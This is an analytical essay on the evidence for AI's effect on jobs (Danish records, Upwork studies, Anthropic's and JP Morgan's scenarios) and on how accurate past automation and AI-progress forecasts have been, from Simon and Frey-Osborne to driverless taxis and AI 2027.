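In July 2026, McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, according to Fortune (2026). That could be true even if AI had a large effect on young workers. Suppose people aged 22 to 25 hold 8% of all jobs and a third of them work in the most exposed occupations. A 16% fall in employment among that third would remove about 0.4% of all jobs. Unemployment would rise by less than that, because some of those people would find other work and others would study for longer or stop looking.

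Evidence from Denmark also shows little overall effect. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to government records of pay and hours. Workers said chatbots saved them about 3% of their time, but their pay and hours didn't change measurably, and the data rule out average effects of more than a couple of per cent.

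The Danish records are better than most for tracking what happened to chatbot users, because they show each person's earnings. But the survey data end in 2024, when most workers used AI to draft text and answer questions, not as an agent that could finish a project. The results also can't be applied directly to people who never got a first job, since a study of existing workers is likely to miss them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' payroll data cover the change in young people's employment, but are less useful for determining whether individual employers stopped hiring because of AI.

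### Freelancers

Clients can change how they use freelancers much faster than companies can change their staff, because most freelance contracts are short and nobody has to be dismissed. Two studies of the online marketplace Upwork therefore offer an early sign of what other employers might do.

Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA followed 49,610 freelancers and nearly 2.3 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models. Freelancers' education, work history and client ratings also became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who would get work, while their hourly rate became more useful. One explanation, according to UCLA Anderson Review, is that AI has narrowed the gap between the work of skilled and less experienced people, so clients see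 them as more interchangeable.

If that explanation is right, AI can reduce the value of expertise without taking over the job. But demand for online freelancers was unusual during the pandemic, and some categories may have been declining anyway. We also can't tell from one marketplace's records whether clients used ChatGPT themselves or gave the work to an employee.

*Work at the Frontier*, OpenAI's November 2026 study with Upwork, looks at freelance work that mentions AI. Fixed budgets for these projects were about 52% higher than for others of the same type posted in the same month, according to MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026). Clients posted hourly rates that were only 1.5% higher, but freelancers worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days, so clients seem to be paying mainly for larger projects.

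These are associations, so they don't show that adding AI to a project makes it larger. Clients with big, complicated projects may be more likely to ask for AI. Both companies also benefit from positive results, since OpenAI sells AI and Upwork makes money when clients hire freelancers.

Upwork reports that contracts for creative work with generative AI grew by 90% in a year, while earnings per contract fell by 13%. Total earnings from this work would therefore have risen by about 65%, but a freelancer who kept the same number of contracts would have earned less.

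### Forecasts of white-collar job loss

Anthropic's leaders and researchers have made some of the most prominent forecasts. The table separates these forecasts from scenarios, which show what would follow from certain assumptions that may or may not be likely.

| Source | Claim | Period | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% | May 2026 to May 2030 | Prediction of what could happen |
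| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic researcher | The number of white-collar workers will fall, even if AI stops improving | Mid-2027 to mid-2030 | Prediction that he considers almost certain |
| Korinek and colleagues, for Anthropic | Employment in mental work falls by 0.5%, 3.9% or 21.5% | Mid-2026 to start of 2030 | Three scenarios, with no probabilities |
| JP Morgan Wealth Management | AI displaces 24 million knowledge workers worldwide | Five years from 2026 | Illustrative scenario |

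Amodei gave his forecast to Axios in May 2025, with a range of one to five years. The earliest date has passed without the rise in unemployment he described, but about three and a half years remain. Fortune (2025) reported Douglas's prediction in June. His claim that today's AI would be enough is bolder in one respect, because it depends entirely on employers learning to use it. But even a slight fall in white-collar employment would make his prediction true, and a recession alone could cause that.

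Anthropic gains customers if employers believe its models can replace staff. But warnings of mass unemployment could also bring regulation the company might not want, so self-interest doesn't fully explain them. Its economists are more cautious than its chief executive, though they too work for a company that sells AI.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues modelled the American economy up to the start of 2030. They divided workers into "cognitive" occupations, which AI can affect directly, and all others.

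| Start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work within AI's reach | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part of this that AI does without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Economic growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive employment, change since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
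| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Pay in cognitive occupations, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other occupations, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

Unemployment reaches Amodei's range only in the extreme scenario. That scenario assumes that AI creates no new tasks for people, and Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* says it would probably require self-improving AI and rapid adoption.

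Cognitive occupations account for 62% of employment in this model, far more than the 37% of jobs that people could do from home. They include teachers, shop staff and registered nurses, whose work is partly physical, but Anthropic's plain-language version gives nursing as an example of a less exposed job that displaced programmers might move into. Because the group is so broad, a fall of 21.5% across it could include much larger falls in a few office occupations.

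In the extreme scenario, AI takes part in almost half of today's cognitive work, but employment in those occupations falls by only about a fifth. Lower pay makes it worthwhile to keep some workers, and faster growth increases demand for what people still do. How the loss divides between jobs and pay depends heavily on how quickly wages adjust, so a forecast of job losses alone can miss most of the harm to workers. If wages adjusted at once, cognitive employment would fall by only 1.3%, but pay would be 42% lower than without AI. If they hardly adjusted, pay would be 2.8% higher, but employment would fall by 28.5%.

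The model stops at 2030 mainly because it leaves out advances in robotics. The 33.6% gain in other occupations depends on this omission, because builders and electricians become scarce while AI speeds up everyone else's work. If robots could do physical work within a few years of software doing knowledge work, that gain could be brief.

Economists who reviewed a draft disagreed about whether the scenarios projected too much change or too little. Some doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all, and some considered the extreme case more of a thought experiment. Others thought the modest case already understated what the data show, or that the model included too little of AI's effect on the speed of research.

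Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults. The median respondent expected that by 2030 AI would match skilled professionals at six of eight listed tasks, but that people would use it for only 40% of the work it could do. The tasks ranged from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. Putting each person's answers into the model gives a median fall of 4.2% in cognitive employment, close to the substantial scenario. These are public expectations, and weak evidence of what will happen.

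### Which scenario adoption resembles

The Census figures provide a rough check on how quickly AI use grows. Korinek and colleagues assume that use follows an S-shaped curve, in which the odds of use (the share of work done with AI divided by the share done without it) grow at a constant rate. The same calculation works for the share of firms that use AI.

| Measure | Change | Time for the odds to double |
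|---|---|---|
| Modest scenario | 10% to 20% in 3.5 years | 36 months |
| Substantial scenario | 10% to 40% in 3.5 years | 16 months |
| Extreme scenario | 10% to 60% in 3.5 years | 11 months |
| US firms in the Census surveys | 18% to 22% in eight months | 22 months |

AI is spreading among firms faster than in the modest scenario and more slowly than in the substantial one. At this rate, half of American firms would use AI by late 2029. Rounding alone could put the true doubling time anywhere from about 18 to 30 months. The comparison also leaves out firms that already use AI and are starting to use it for more of their work. If they are doing so quickly, the extreme scenario remains possible.

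Employment data can't yet distinguish between the scenarios either. All three start from the same level of use in mid-2026, and almost all their differences appear after 2027. Korinek and colleagues would expect low unemployment today in any of them.

### How JP Morgan gets 24 million

JP Morgan's scenario starts from what companies spend on AI. It assumes that half of this spending goes towards replacing jobs that companies would otherwise have filled, and that AI costs half as much as the workers it replaces. The pay that disappears is then:

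pay replaced = AI spending × share spent on replacement / cost of AI relative to workers

If half of AI spending goes on replacing workers and AI costs half as much as they do, every dollar of AI spending removes a dollar of pay. The estimate of 24 million jobs is very sensitive to these assumptions. If only a quarter of the spending went on replacement, the total would be 12 million. If AI cost a tenth as much as workers and spending stayed the same, it would be 120 million, although companies might run out of work that AI could do long before then. The bank thinks AI is more likely to transform jobs than to eliminate them. It has less at stake than an AI developer, though it does advise people on where to invest.

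Two thirds of the losses, or 16 million jobs over five years, could fall in the United States. That would be 3.2 million jobs a year, about 2% of all American jobs and more than four times the rate at which manufacturing lost jobs in the 2000s.

Even losses on that scale would not require mass layoffs. If they all fell on the roughly 100 million Americans in cognitive occupations, employers would have to cut 3.2% of those jobs a year. Korinek and colleagues report that from 2010 to 2019, about 0.84% of these workers became unemployed each month, or roughly 10% a year, and others moved straight to another employer. Employers could make the cuts by not refilling about a third of the jobs that the newly unemployed had held. Most existing staff would keep their jobs, but graduates and other people looking for work would find far fewer openings.

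## How accurate have earlier automation forecasts been?

In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. This is one of the few forecasts of its kind old enough to check, and it was badly wrong. In 1985 no robot could have cleaned a house, and software could barely follow ordinary speech. Simon didn't expect such machines to cause mass unemployment, because he thought people would keep the work at which they had the greatest relative advantage.

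One of Herbert Simon's narrower forecasts did better. In 1958 he and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue did beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it took until 1997, about four times as long as they expected.

### The 47% estimate

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of computerisation. With machine learning researchers, they first judged whether each of 70 occupations could be fully automated. They then used a statistical model, based on those judgements and data on how much dexterity, originality and social skill each job requires, to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be computerised. "High risk" meant a probability above 70%.

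Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs could be automated, not how many would disappear, and they gave only a loose timeframe of "perhaps a decade or two". Total US employment grew by roughly 15% in the first decade. The last column below uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual estimates.

| Occupation | Probability of automation | US employment, 2013 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 99% | Fell by more than half |
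| Cashiers | 97% | Little change |
| Restaurant cooks | 96% | Rose |
| Accountants and auditors | 94% | Rose |
| Heavy-truck drivers | 79% | Rose |
| Software developers (applications) | 4% | Rose |

These employment figures can't disprove the estimate, since an occupation can grow while becoming easier to automate. Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations is more revealing. They rated restaurant cooks as almost certain to be automatable and software developers as very unlikely to be, but AI now writes a great deal of code, while robots still can't cook a simple meal unaided. They had expected creative work to be as hard to automate as work that requires dexterity.

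### Radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. Both periods have passed, and AI can match specialists at finding particular abnormalities in some kinds of scan, but it hasn't replaced radiologists.

The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016, and used over 250 AI models. Hinton told the newspaper that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. But his advice covered the whole job, and if hospitals had followed it, they would have had fewer new radiologists from the early 2020s, when they needed more.

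### Driverless taxis

Self-driving cars have the longest record of company promises with specific dates. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In 2016 Ford promised a fleet without steering wheels by 2021, and Lyft co-founder John Zimmer expected most Lyft rides to be autonomous by the same year. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted a million Tesla robotaxis by the end of 2020.

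Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020. Brin's forecast was therefore about three years too early for a first, limited service, and the promises about large fleets were off by much more.

Waymo has grown quickly since then, from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. By September it served 14 cities, as Compton (2026) reports in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. In California alone it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides that month, or about 51,000 a day. If a human driver completes 20 rides a day, that is the work of roughly 2,500 drivers. Hubbard (2026) adds in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of the miles carry no passenger.

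This is still a very small share of the market. Waymo was giving about 150,000 rides a week in late 2024, when driverless cars made 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips. If the market hasn't grown, 500,000 a week is about 0.9%, not counting Waymo's competitors. LEAP's median expert expected 7.3% in 2027. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains why he expected only 2.2%. He assumed that the share would double each year:

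0.27% × 2³ ≈ 2.2%

Mayland's slower curve has fit better so far. He expected city-by-city regulation to hold back deployment, and thought an accident followed by a regulatory backlash could make even his forecast too high.

A good average safety record doesn't guarantee permission to operate. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from its freeways after two incidents, in one of which three of its cars entered an active construction zone. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market, according to Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026). El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) summarises the company's own data, which, if right, show 82% fewer injury crashes over 271.3 million miles than human drivers have in the same areas.

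### Translators

AI has measurably displaced human translators. Respondents to AI Impacts' 2016 survey expected AI to translate as well as a fluent amateur by about 2024, and it probably could by then for widely spoken languages.

In 2025 Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared American local labour markets where the use of machine translation had grown at different rates. Where use rose by one percentage point more, growth in translators' employment was about 0.7 points lower. They estimated that the United States had about 28,000 fewer translation jobs by 2023 than it would otherwise have had. Employers never created most of these jobs, so the losses don't show up in a count of translators before and after. For this estimate, they assumed that translators' employment would otherwise have grown at similar rates in these markets.

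Most translation needs no licence, and a client can switch to software without redesigning anything. Radiology is also mostly work with information, but a hospital is held responsible for a missed tumour.

### Milestones from the 2016 survey

The AI Impacts surveys asked about dozens of narrower abilities, some of which are now old enough to score. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, judged that researchers had expected nine milestones by March 2023 and that ten had happened. He also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability *p* that forecasters gave each event and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't:

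Brier score = average of (p − o)²

A perfect forecaster scores zero, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21, only slightly better than always answering 50%. Their score worsened to 0.26 when Levermore lengthened their predicted waiting times by half, and to 0.29 when he assumed progress 1.5 times as fast as they had predicted. Their timing was therefore about right on average, although they were poor at predicting which milestones would come first. Some of Levermore's judgements about what had happened were subjective.

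Forecasts about games had mixed results. Researchers gave an even chance that AI would beat professional testers at all Atari games by 2026, and DeepMind's Agent57 came close enough in 2020 for *Atari early* to count the milestone as met. Researchers had also expected human-level play at *Angry Birds* within four years, but the same note found that this milestone was overdue.

Later survey respondents thought the 2016 group had been too optimistic. Grace and colleagues found that respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey.

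The 2023 respondents now look far too cautious about mathematics. They estimated that it would take until about 2050 for AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes. In November 2026, thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved one of them, the Riemann Hypothesis. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic has since cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If mathematicians accept the proof, AI reached the milestone more than 20 years early, though with a human collaborator.

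LEAP's experts gave a 20% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2030. But the question follows the Clay Institute's rules, which require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. A proof published in late 2026 couldn't count before late 2028. The prize for the only Millennium problem solved earlier was announced seven years after publication. Because of these delays, forecasters can badly misjudge an AI ability and still appear correct for years.

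### Recent forecasts for benchmarks

LEAP's experts have also been too cautious about programming. Late in 2025 they predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

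That is a striking miss, but it is based on very few problems. A reader pointed out in a comment that the set had only 15, and that the best earlier models had each solved one. GPT-5.2 solved five, so the gap between 14% and 33% is three problems. Earlier models had together solved three different problems, so AI models as a group had improved less than the record score suggests.

The forecasts for METR's 80% time horizon came closer. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public three. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR published a result of three hours and six minutes on 8 May, while people were still answering the survey. That result was for Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI Futures Project dates to 7 April and says was used inside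 Anthropic from 24 February. Forecasters were therefore partly wrong about what AI could already do, because METR published its measurement weeks after the model appeared.

A different group did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people on their predictions for the end of 2025. Most had found the survey through a newsletter and social media posts about AI, and half expected HLMI by 2030, so they were unusually confident about rapid progress.

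| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning problems (RE-Bench, human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Real programming problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
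| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

People who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) before 2030 were no more accurate in forecasting short-term benchmark results than those who expected it later. Accuracy on these forecasts is therefore weak evidence about whose long-term date is right. Two people can expect the same scores next year but disagree about how much those scores matter for real work, and so predict HLMI decades apart.

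### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* contains enough numerical predictions to be tested as a whole. In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that change had happened, on average, at 65% of the pace in the scenario.

The individual predictions varied a lot in accuracy. The scenario predicted that the top SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation took four months longer than predicted to reach $500 billion. METR's 80% horizon grew at 66% of the pace in the scenario's original graph, but that graph contained an error, and growth was 104% of the pace in a corrected version.

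The average also depends on how the predictions are weighted. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged across categories because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Weighting every prediction equally gives 75%. The weakest component, AI's speedup of software research, scored 17%. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, a member of the *AI 2027* team said this was mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of the starting level, not because growth had been so slow.

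The later rise to between 70% and 90%, with 75% as a working figure, may be partly because the AI Futures Project changed what it counted. Its August update left out the expired predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, including the one for SWE-bench, where progress was slow. The update also recorded some clear misses: China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described, AI companies' security was weaker than it predicted, and public concern about AI had hardly grown.

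At 65% to 75% of the predicted pace, something the scenario placed two years after publication would take 32 to 37 months. That delay of eight to 13 months is small compared with the decades that separate other forecasts. However, the grading covers only the first 16 months of the scenario, before AI is supposed to take over AI research. The group has since moved its dates earlier, after METR's report on Anthropic.

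Model-based forecasts can also underestimate the pace of progress because of a single wrong input, even when other inputs are accurate. A comment on Lifland and Kokotajlo's post quotes a retrospective on an influential forecast by Ajeya Cotra, which estimated how much computing power advanced AI would need. She predicted spending and chip prices well, but assumed that training methods would improve by 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, that is a 243-fold improvement instead of the 3.7-fold improvement she assumed.

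### Is digital early and physical late?

Past forecasts suggest that AI masters digital tasks, such as mathematics and coding, sooner than forecast and physical or regulated work, such as driving taxis and radiology, later, though there are several exceptions.

Some digital abilities came later than forecast, including playing *Angry Birds* and becoming chess champion, which Simon had predicted. Brundage, who scored his own predictions, had expected a deep learning program to finish in the top three of an annual *StarCraft* tournament, but the best one came fourth. The shortfall on SWE-bench Verified is a weaker example, because an OpenAI audit in 2026 found faulty tests in at least 82 of the 500 problems, which would make a score of 88% very hard to reach honestly.

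Some AI deployment happened sooner than forecast. The three AI companies' revenue was almost twice the median forecast, even though the forecasters were more optimistic about AI than most people. A forecaster on the blog Planned Obsolescence also greatly underestimated revenue, despite somewhat overestimating benchmark scores. The revenue shows that customers adopted the products quickly, but it doesn't measure how many workers AI replaces.

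Machines can also gain physical abilities earlier than people expect. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of something very hard to program. Six years later Google revealed that it had been testing self-driving cars on public roads. The designer of the Robot Olympics was also surprised by how soon robots completed his challenges.

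Distinguishing what machines can do from what they are allowed to do fits the record better than distinguishing digital from physical work. The longest delays came where a mistake could kill someone and an organisation would be held responsible. That explains the delays in radiology, which is mostly digital, as well as in taxis, but not why robots can't yet cook.

### Which forecasts people remember

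Simon's and Hinton's forecasts are famous partly because they were wrong. People rarely quote cautious forecasts that came true, or predictions that little would change. Any list of well-known forecasts will therefore make experts look less accurate than they are, and probably more optimistic too.

Complete records are a better test of accuracy than forecasts picked out because of how they turned out. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded all 69 forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025, most of them for the following year. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. However, the report grades its own forecasts, and a hit rate means little without knowing how bold the forecasts were.

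Timing also biases the record, because the only forecasts from recent surveys that we can score by 2026 are short-term ones. A forecast that AI will automate surgery in 2060 can't be scored yet.

### How far to move the dates

Earlier forecasts give little reason to change the estimated dates for when AI could do most human work. Simon's 1965 forecast is the only clear one whose deadline has passed, and the second decade of Frey and Osborne's forecast runs until 2033. Simon's error shows that a famous expert can be wrong by many decades, which justifies a wide range of dates but not a later median.

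For knowledge work, it makes sense to move LEAP's dates for software and mathematics earlier, perhaps by a year or two for the eight-hour programming task that its experts expect in 2030. The case for moving their 2050 date for AGI is much weaker, because that date depends on the slowest occupations and on experts agreeing, and no forecast of that kind has resolved. The AI Futures Project's dates need a smaller correction in the opposite direction. Progress was 65% to 90% as fast as its scenario predicted, so the wait might be 1.1 to 1.5 times as long as the group says, although the group has changed its methods since that scenario.

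Forecasts of deployment in physical or safety-critical work need the largest correction. Brin predicted five years for driverless cars, but it took eight to open a service in one part of one city. Six years after that, they still make only about 1% of American ride-hailing trips. When a robot company gives a date for a product that could hurt someone, it is safer to treat it as the date of a first limited service and to allow at least another decade before such products do most of the work. This rule is based mainly on one industry, and it shouldn't apply to software that customers can start using the same day.
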